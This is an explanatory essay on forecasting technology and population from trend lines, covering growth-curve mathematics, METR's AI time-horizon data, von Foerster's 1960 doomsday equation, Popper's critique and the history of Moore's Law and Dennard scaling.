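# Moore's Law, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and the dispute over forecasting from graphs of time

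## What a trend line over time says, and what it leaves out

A forecaster makes a trend line over time by drawing a line through dated measurements of some quantity and extending it beyond the last one. The best-known example in technology is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on an economical computer chip doubles at a steady interval. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a much broader claim from such graphs, the law of accelerating returns, which says that technology grows at least exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley, found "a steady exponential increase" in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

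People have long disagreed about whether to forecast this way. Some trust a measured trend more than any theory of its causes, because the theory relies on poorly measured quantities and untested abstractions. The economist Robin Hanson leans toward this view, and warns against untested abstractions in *Vet Abstractions*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a trend is only as stable as the people, machines and money that produce it, so a forecaster has to model those.

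### Exponential growth, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest behave like this, because each year's interest is a constant percentage of whatever is already in the account. The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double, and it stays the same however large the quantity becomes. With a starting value $y_0$ and a doubling time of $T$ years, the value after $t$ years is

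$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives the doubling time in years, so savings that grow 7% a year double in about ten years. The table below shows a quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every four years.

| Year | Value | Gain over the last four years | Base-10 logarithm of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 | 1.60 |
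| 12 | 80 | 40 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 160 | 80 | 2.20 |

When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each gain is twice the one before, so on ordinary graph paper the curve looks nearly flat for a while and then climbs steeply. The quantity's base-10 logarithm, which is the power to which 10 is raised to get that quantity, goes up by about 0.30 with every doubling. A logarithmic scale spaces the vertical axis by these logarithms, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much height as the step from 80 to 160. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

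Much of the logarithmic scale's appeal to forecasters is that straight lines are easy to judge by eye and extend with a ruler. But the scale also makes large errors look small. On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 10 billion, an error of a factor of two moves a point by only 3% of the graph's height, so a forecast that is twice too high can still appear almost on the line.

### Four curves through the same points

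Imagine an engineer who measures the speed of some device every two years and gets 10.3, 13.7, 19.6, 27.9 and 39.2. (The numbers are invented.) Four formulas, each with a different kind of growth behind it, come within 10% of every one of her measurements:

- exponential: $y = 10 \cdot 2^{t/4}$
- double exponential: $y = 10 \cdot 2^{\,2(2^{t/8}-1)}$
- hyperbola: $y = 2560/(16-t)^2$
- S-curve: $y = 100/(1 + 9 \cdot 6^{-t/8})$

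| Year | Measured | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 6 | 27.9 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | | 56.6 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 51.1 |
| 12 | | 80 | 126 | 160 | 62 |
| 16 | | 160 | 640 | infinite | 80 |
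| 24 | | 640 | 163,840 | | 96 |

The exponential doubles every four years forever. In double exponential growth, the exponential rate also rises exponentially. In this example, the number of doublings per year doubles every eight years, and the first four doublings take about 4.7, 3.3, 2.6 and 2.1 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but the formula has a finite value at every date.

The hyperbola's doubling times shorten faster. Each is about 71% as long as the one before (4.7 years, 3.3, 2.3, 1.7 and so on), and the infinite series of them adds up to exactly 16 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 16. No real device can do that, and the sensible reading is that some other rule must take over before then. Such a curve comes from feedback stronger than compound interest. In this example, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the speed quadruples.

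An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit, in this case 100. Its turning point, where the yearly gains begin to shrink, comes at half the limit, shortly before year 10.

With better instruments, the engineer could rule out some of these curves. The hyperbola and the S-curve differ by 20% in year 4, so measurements accurate to 1% would separate them. Such measurements would hardly help to separate the hyperbola from the double exponential, because the two stay within 1% of each other for the whole eight years. Eight years later, the double exponential is at 640 and the hyperbola has no finite value.

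The S-curve causes the most trouble in practice, because nearly everyone agrees that growth must stop somewhere and would like to know where. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data are so little help. The commonest S-curve, the logistic, obeys the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where $k$ is the initial growth rate and $L$ the limit. While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1, and what remains is the equation for exponential growth. The early measurements therefore carry plenty of information about $k$ and next to none about $L$. It can be worse than that. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their limit, so that even endlessly many perfect measurements from that stretch would not distinguish a low limit from a high one. Something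 similar can happen when a new product spreads: the first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the rest of the population behaves differently, sales to enthusiasts tell a forecaster nothing about where sales will level off.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point too close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived, and the estimated turning point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real turning point came. Forecasters have made the same mistake with real epidemics. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

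METR's data on AI time horizons provide a current example. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and places the curve's turning point at 6 June 2025. The paper also models AI ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. The projections from this second model stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

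The date of that single turning point is suspect because it falls less than six months before the end of the data, about where an S-curve fitted too early usually puts it. METR has since extended its record to May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still describe the growth as exponential. This is evidence against the single S-curve, whose gains should have been shrinking for eleven months by then, but not against the two-part model, which diverges from the exponential only just after the record ends. Ge and colleagues offer their curves as a plausible alternative to the exponential and do not claim to have refuted it.

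### Three uses of time on a graph

Codling moths are a pest of apple trees, and growers want to spray at about the time the eggs hatch. *Using Degree Days to Time Treatments for Insect Pests* (Murray, 2020) reports that hatching in Logan, Utah, began on 15 May in 2005, 5 May in 2006 and 30 April in 2007. A grower who had recorded those dates could use the calendar in more than one way to decide when to spray.

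She can simply keep the record. Time then only puts the observations in order, and she needs no opinion about why the eggs hatched when they did. Nguyen and Fithian use time in the same way. They estimate each AI's time horizon from its successes and failures on 228 tasks and from how long each task takes a human, and they use the AI's release date only to draw the graph. The exponential rise in that graph is a discovery about the past.

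A grower can also spray on 1 May every year. Insects develop as heat accumulates, so the date works tolerably well as a stand-in for warmth if about the same amount has built up by then each year. Entomologists measure this heat in degree days, where each day adds the number of degrees by which its average temperature exceeds the threshold below which the insect stops developing. In an unusual year, the date is no longer a good stand-in. Ohio State University Extension reports that many plants bloomed, and insects emerged, three weeks earlier in the warm spring of 1998 than in the cool spring of 1997. Murray recommends counting degree days instead of using the calendar if the grower can get accurate weather data.

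Economists openly add a time trend to an equation as a stand-in for influences they have left out, such as changes in consumer tastes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Time Trends*, how well this works depends on how the trend correlates with the variables the equation includes and those it omits.

In technology, time mostly stands in for effort, production and money. Suppose that the speed of the engineer's device is proportional to the square root of the number of people working on it, and that this number has doubled every two years. Over eight years the staff grows 16-fold and the speed fourfold, which reproduces the exponential in the table exactly. A graph of speed against the date would not show the size of the staff. Yet if hiring stops in year 8, the speed stays at 40, and if the staff starts doubling every year instead, the speed reaches 640 in year 16, compared with 160 on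 the trend line. A forecaster who knows about the staff will do better in both cases, provided that the square-root rule is right and somebody can predict the hiring, which makes two assumptions that could fail, compared with one for the trend line.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts METR's time horizon from growth in computing power instead of from the date. It divides the time horizon's past growth rate by the past growth rate of the computing power OpenAI used, then multiplies the result by the expected future growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long.

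The grower could also draw a straight line through her three dates, but that would be a mistake. Hatching came an average of 7.5 days earlier each year, so by 2018 the line puts it in the first week of February, in the middle of a Utah winter. She would be treating time as a cause. Few forecasters would say that the passing of years makes eggs hatch, but they assume it when they extend a line without asking whether the warmth, or the staff, will keep pace with it.

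Psychologists who study children have worried about this for decades, because so many of their graphs have age along the bottom. Ten-year-olds can do many things that five-year-olds cannot, but age itself does not cause the change, as McGurk (1980) insists in *Some Methodological Issues in Developmental Research*. Experience and bodily maturation cause it, and both take time. Wohlwill (1970), in *The Age Variable in Psychological Research*, reports the complaint that age is at best shorthand for such causes and at worst "a cloak for our ignorance".

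A close fit between a quantity and the date is weaker evidence than it looks. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. A random walk without drift has no trend, but a straight line in time fitted to one will typically seem to account for about 44% of the variation, no matter how long the series is. The standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one. Economists have no generally accepted definition of a trend, as White and Granger (2011) point out in *Consideration of Trends in Time Series*, where they repeat a colleague's remark that "no one understands trends, but everyone sees them in the data". METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, a figure that Ge and colleagues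 cite, so a random walk without drift is a poor explanation of it. But the close fit doesn't show whether the date or something that grew alongside it is the better guide to what comes next.

Wohlwill still saw a use for graphs of change against age. Children grow taller whether they live on milk, cereal and beef or on rice and potato soup, although diet may affect how fast they grow and how tall. When a change takes the same general course under widely different conditions, he argued, psychologists can plot it against age without first identifying its causes. Swimming is one of his examples of a skill that does not qualify, because only children with the relevant experience get steadily better at it with age. A trend line for a technology would be justified in the same way as one for height if the trend had kept its course while the people, funds and methods behind it changed a good deal.

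## Forecasts from growth curves before Moore's Law, 1904 to 1965

Forecasters, including the American historian Henry Adams, were extending growth curves long before anyone made computer chips. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Some of the growth came from mining more coal and the rest from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840.

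Adams applied the same rate to ocean steamers. In 1905 a small sum bought the use of 30,000 horsepower for an ocean crossing, and halving that figure every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought this accurate enough, though he didn't report the actual horsepower of an 1835 steamer. He had no figures for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, and said the exact period hardly mattered until people accepted that there was an acceleration.

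He then extended the curve and wrote that an American living in the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Ten more doublings after 1900 would have multiplied the power from coal by about a thousand, but world energy use grew roughly tenfold over the century.

Adams also noticed that the effort behind the curve was growing. He estimated that the number of people pursuing new forces had risen from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He took this as another sign of acceleration and did not ask what would happen to the curve if the number of scientists and engineers stopped growing.

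In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", finished on 1 January 1909 and included in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams calculated dates for the phases of human thought. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He proposed that thought also passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is about 17, so an Electric Phase would end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would follow and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

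Adams took only one duration in this scheme, the 300 years, from history. He got the 90,000 years of the earlier Religious Phase by squaring 300. Worse, the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a calculation in months ends the Electric Phase in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. A calculation in decades ends it in about 1955. The rule also doesn't end the sequence in 1921. Repeated square roots approach 1, so the phases would go on forever, with their lengths approaching one year.

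It is unclear how seriously Adams took his dates. He left physicists to try another formula if his didn't fit the facts, and Burich (1987) points out that Adams had learned by then that scientists no longer claimed certainty for their laws.

### An equation for doomsday

The journal *Science* published a far more careful attempt in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. With two of his students, he collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a single formula to fit them. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) concluded that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

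Their argument starts from growth per head, $\alpha$, defined as births minus deaths per person per year. A population of $N$ people grows by $\alpha N$ a year, so growth is exponential if $\alpha$ stays constant. In most species $\alpha$ falls as the population rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey, and the population follows an S-curve. Biologists had fitted such curves to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

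People might be different, von Foerster and colleagues argued, because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then be better at keeping its members alive, and growth per head would rise with $N$:

$$\alpha = aN^{1/k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+1/k}$$

Here $a$ and $k$ are constants to be found from the data. The solution is

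$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

where $K$ is a third constant, which depends on the other two, and $t_0$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

This is hyperbolic growth. When $k = 1$, the yearly increase is proportional to $N^2$, and $1/N$ falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at $t_0$. Each doubling of the population takes half the time remaining before $t_0$.

The best fit to the 24 estimates had $k = 0.990$, very close to 1:

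$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7%, which is small for two thousand years of rough estimates. The doomsday date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

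"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treated its forecast as safe because it extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is correct in calendar years, but measured in doublings the extrapolation was longer than the whole record. The paper's formula has the population doubling nearly five times between the year 0 and 1958, and nearly five times more between 1958 and the middle of 2024.

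They predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had always kept the food supply up with population. To prevent this, they called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. At the time, that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

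Von Foerster almost certainly didn't expect an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said so within weeks, and described the equation as a way to get attention for population control. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and takes self-regulation to be its real subject. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found the question harder to settle. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), he writes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character. Von Foerster defended the article in print, and even prepared a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke. Plenty of readers took the equation at face value, so it is fair to check it as a forecast. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography were still citing it in the 1980s, according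 to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

### When and why population left the curve

The table below compares the formula's values with the actual world population. The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 come from the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, those for 2000 to 2020 from Worldometer, and those for January 2026 from StatisticsTimes.

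| Date | Formula (billions) | Real (billions) | Yearly growth on the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mid-1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

The forecast is still too high if doomsday moves to 2032, the late end of the margin of error. With the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 29 billion people for January 2026.

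For its first three decades, though, the formula underestimated world population. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. He found that the curve beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). The world reached five billion people in 1987, when the formula gives 4.7 billion. SciTechDaily says population fell behind the curve from about 1993, but *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) puts it still ahead in 1994.

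The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. That was well above the 1.6% that the formula gives for that year. The rate then fell as the population grew, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had assumed it would rise with population. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the real population ahead of the curve, and that lead took about thirty years to disappear. Comparing only the population with the curve would therefore have shown nothing wrong until the 1990s. Comparing growth rates would have shown the problem sooner, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the widening gap from the late 1970s.

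Growth slowed because births and deaths, which the formula combines into one number, behave differently. Most of the acceleration before 1960 came from falling deaths, especially among children. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, explains in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that this source of growth had to shrink once child mortality was low. From then on, only more births could have raised the growth rate, and births have a biological limit. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity. To match the formula in 2020, they would have needed to average about two babies each every three years, and by January 2026 between four and five babies each a year.

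Births fell instead. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives reasons including the survival of more children, the move from farms to cities, and women's access to education, paid work and contraception. By 2025 the average was 2.24 children per woman, close to the target von Foerster had set for his peoplo-stat, though no central mechanism had brought it there. Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children.

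One of von Foerster's correspondents had predicted this. In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant in middle age and had two teenage daughters, wrote to him after reading about the paper in Time. In the letter, which MacEachern found, she argued that overpopulation would soon resolve itself if women could have only the children they wanted.

This episode is some evidence against the view that forecasters who know the cause of a trend do better than those who only extend it. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a cause, quite possibly a real one. Ediev thinks the close fit may reflect a feedback in which more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge keeps more people alive. (Forecasters have since fitted hyperbolas to world economic output too.) But von Foerster and colleagues never measured coalitions, communication or technology. They took all their constants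 from the population figures, so their causal account explained the shape of the curve but gave them no independent way to tell when it would change.

The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that specialists in 1960 already understood where population growth came from and had no reason to expect it to keep accelerating. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told the magazine that nobody then knew the peak was so close. Both can be right. A causal model that attributed growth to falling child mortality would have been enough to predict that the acceleration would end, but not when.

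The two thousand years of steady acceleration were also partly an illusion. Yakovenko refitted the curve to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that this hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a slower curve. The yearly increase quadrupled at the changeover, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but because the data depart from it after 2000, he instead forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people that year. This forecast already looks too low, since Worldometer's figure for mid-2025 was 8.23 billion, with about 70 million people being added every year. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but the difference in 2023 was only about five months of growth.

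The Complexity Science Hub scheduled its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, organised by Yakovenko, for 12 and 13 November in Vienna. The programme ranged from the mathematics of singularities to "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper had published the general objection to forecasting from trends three years before the doomsday paper. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief that history follows laws of development from which one can predict the future. Popper argued that a law of nature holds at all times and places, while a trend is a fact about a particular time and place. One of his examples was the growth of the world's population. Scientists can base predictions on laws and a description of the conditions to which they apply, but not on a trend alone, because a trend that has lasted for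 hundreds or thousands of years may change within a decade.

Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can often explain them, but he argued that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Karl Marx, for example, expected the means of production to keep accumulating. Popper replied that nobody should count on this if the population were shrinking fast. He thought historicists mistakenly treated trends as unconditional because they could not imagine the conditions changing.

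When von Foerster and colleagues ran their formula backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any estimate of the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption about communication loses some of its meaning in the remote past. They were less careful about the future. They reasoned that because technology had kept pace with population for more than 100 generations, it would do so for at least three more. Technology did keep pace, but the number of children per family changed.

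In remarks quoted by News.at, Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistakenly turned temporary demographic changes into timeless universal laws, a criticism close to Popper's. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall gives the same warning about forecasts of technological change and AI, where the current pace may be real and important but need not lead to endless acceleration.

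The best reply to Popper is that his argument rules out certainty about trends, but most people who extend a line want only good odds. Conditions can be stable enough to provide them, and every prediction depends on some conditions staying stable. Even an astronomer who uses the law of gravity to calculate the date of an eclipse assumes that no stray star will pass through the solar system first. A planner in 1960 who used the doomsday formula to forecast the world's population in 1970 would have got 3.3 billion, which was about 10% too low but still better than the usual projections of the time.

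How long a forecast from a growth curve holds depends on the conditions behind the growth, which a forecaster can sometimes examine directly. The population growth rate could keep rising only while child mortality could still fall and parents kept having large families. Demographers could study both conditions in 1960. The first was bound to end, since child mortality cannot fall below zero.

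## Moore's Law, 1965 to 2026: an observation that became an industry plan

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, forecast that the most economical computer chip, which then held about 50 components, would hold 65,000 by 1975. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research and development at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote the four-page article for a trade magazine. Like the doomsday paper five years earlier, it extended a curve, but Moore, unlike von Foerster, examined whether the conditions that the curve depended on would last.

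### The cheapest chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many transistors and other components at once, instead of wiring separate parts together. In 1965 a chip cost about the same to make and package whether it held a few components or many, so extra components spread the cost more thinly. But every extra component was another chance of a fault that ruined the whole chip. If a chip costs $F$ to make and holds $n$ components, and a fraction $Y(n)$ of such chips work, the cost per usable component is

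$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n \cdot Y(n)}$$

As an invented example, suppose a chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components, 95% of chips work and each component costs $1.05. With 50 components, 60% work and the cost per component falls to 33 cents. With 100 components, only 20% work and the cost rises to 50 cents, so components are cheapest on a chip with around 50 of them. If engineers then reduce faults until 60% of the 100-component chips work, the cost per component on those chips falls to 17 cents, making the larger chip cheaper per component.

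Moore drew this U-shaped cost curve for different years. The minimum was at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. The 1970 chip would cost twice as much as the 1965 one and hold twenty times as many components.

The forecast for 1975 came from a second graph. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 in an internal paper that he then turned into the article. The line started with a single transistor in 1959 and doubled every year, which gives 64 components in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. Moore's two arguments don't quite agree, since the line gives about 2,000 components for 1970, twice the number he took from the cost curves.

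Moore forecast ten more doublings from a record of six. He admitted that the longer term was less certain, but he had checked for obstacles. A quarter of a square inch could hold 65,000 components at dimensions manufacturers could already achieve. Reducing faults would take engineering effort but no new science. He worried less about heat than one might expect, because a flat chip can be cooled through its surface. He also noted that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area.

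Moore didn't expect his forecast to be very precise. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he later explained that he had mainly wanted to persuade readers that chips would be important in the long run. The Computer History Museum's *2015* also describes the forecast as an attempt to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers.

### Moore takes the line apart, 1975

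Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, reviewed the forecast at an engineering conference. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had roughly doubled every year, and he divided the growth since 1959 into its sources. The doublings in the table are the base-2 logarithms of the factors he gave for each source.

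| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All together | about 64,000 | 16 |

Cleverness meant wasting less of the chip. Designers had learned to fill it with components instead of wiring and the gaps that isolate components. Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old rates, but designers had little wasted space left to recover. His newest example was a charge-coupled device, a type of memory that passes packets of electric charge from one location to the next and needs no contacts to the components inside the array. Its components were already packed almost as tightly as possible, and he thought better packing could increase density by at most another factor of four.

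Excluding gains from cleverness, the table shows 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast that growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore had measured the causes of the trend, found that one was running out, and changed the slope of his forecast before the data showed any change. Critics of trend lines recommend this method, and it worked fairly well, since the doubling time was close to two years by the late 1970s. But Moore got the timing wrong, as *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains. He expected charge-coupled memories to keep the old pace going for a few years, but they failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore also had an advantage over outside forecasters, because both of his papers drew on products that his own company had not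 yet released.

The accuracy of Moore's 1965 forecast is harder to judge than Intel suggests. Intel's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a page of company history, credits a memory chip released in 1975 with 65,536 transistors, which would put Moore within 1%. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi (2002) found no such chip. Intel's largest memories in 1975 held 16,384 bits, and its first with 65,536 came in 1979. Moore plotted a charge-coupled device at about 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000.

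This affects the table, because Moore calculated the factor of 100 for cleverness by dividing the predicted total by the other two factors. With 32,000 components, cleverness contributed a factor of 50, still the largest of the three. With 16,384, it contributed about 26, less than finer lines did. The forecast was very good for an extrapolation from five points. After ten years it was too high by a factor of two to four, which means that components had doubled eight or nine times instead of ten.

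### Several laws with one name

Moore had also changed what he was counting. In 1965 he forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on sale. The charge-coupled memory was probably not the cheapest way to buy components in 1975, and Intel stopped making it within months. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that few products of those years came near the limit of what factories could make. Mollick points out that leaving those products out made the growth look more regular than it was.

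Others stretched the idea further. Tuomi traces how the doubling of components became a doubling of a chip's processing power, then of computing power in general, then a halving of the price of computing. Writers usually put the doubling period at 18 months, a figure Moore denied giving. He said an Intel colleague got it by combining the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds.

Tuomi tested these versions and concluded that none had been valid. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every 18 months would give the Pentium 4 of 2000 about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had. Growth was also uneven. Transistor counts doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Early evidence didn't support the price version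 either. Studies available around 1990 found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20 to 30% a year, which halves them in two to three years.

A chip's position relative to the trend also depends on which date is plotted. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. At one doubling every two years, that seven-year difference changes the chip's position relative to the trend by a factor of about eleven.

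But Tuomi's figures support the version that Moore gave in 1975. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a little over 14 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 to 25 months. Doubling the 1971 count every two years would have given a forecast of 52 million for 2000, about a quarter too high. Some of the irregularity comes from packaging. The Pentium Pro and Pentium II kept part of their fast memory on a separate chip in the same package, so counting only the main chip understates their transistor totals. Later processors brought that memory back onto the main chip, and the count for one Celeron processor jumped from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within months.

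Mollick agrees with Tuomi that Moore's Law was a succession of different laws, but finds that it stabilized in the VLSI era (very large-scale integration, chips with over 100,000 components), which began in the late 1970s. He plotted the density of 43 memory chips from five generations, up to the mid-1990s, and found a doubling time of about 26 months. Tuomi's criticism is therefore a good reason to ask which quantity a speaker means, but not to dismiss the two-year doubling of transistors. The criticism most weakens forecasts over a few years, because the actual pace was far from the average for long stretches.

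### Why smaller transistors were better transistors

For about thirty years, chips gained faster transistors as well as more of them. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rules that made this possible. A MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips, is a switch. Its gate is a conductor that sits on a thin layer of insulator, with a silicon channel underneath. When the gate reaches the threshold voltage, the transistor turns on and current flows through the channel.

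Shortening the channel alone makes a bad switch, because the electric fields at its two ends spread into the middle and the gate loses control. Dennard and colleagues at IBM instead divided all lengths, including the thickness of the insulator, and all voltages by a factor $\kappa$. They multiplied by $\kappa$ the concentration of the impurities that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts.

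Voltage and distance then fall together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same. The other effects follow from that:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Voltage $V$ | $1/\kappa$ |
| Current $I$ | $1/\kappa$ |
| Capacitance $C$ (charge stored per volt) | $1/\kappa$ |
| Switching delay, proportional to $VC/I$ | $1/\kappa$ |
| Power per circuit, $VI$ | $1/\kappa^2$ |
| Area per circuit | $1/\kappa^2$ |
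| Power per unit of area | unchanged |

Capacitance falls only by $\kappa$ because the area shrinks by $\kappa^2$ while the insulator gets thinner by $\kappa$. The last line follows from the two above it, since each circuit's power falls in proportion to its area. A typical new generation of chips had a $\kappa$ of about 1.4. Each transistor then needed half the area and half the power and switched 1.4 times as fast, so a manufacturer could fit twice as many on a chip without making it hotter.

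Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with $\kappa = 5$. They made transistors with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the small transistors behaved much like the large ones. However, a transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a little current, which falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold. The steepness of that fall depends on temperature and does not scale with the transistor's size, so a lower threshold voltage means much more leakage. Dennard and colleagues warned that this would be a problem for memory chips in particular.

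### Clock speeds stop, transistor counts don't

A processor works in time with a clock, whose speed in gigahertz (GHz) is the number of ticks in a billionth of a second. Clock speeds roughly doubled with each generation of chips in the 1990s. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributes a factor of 1.4 per generation to faster transistors and the other factor of 1.4 to designers, who gave the processor less to do between ticks. Designers could not keep reducing that work indefinitely, because the processor has to do some work between ticks.

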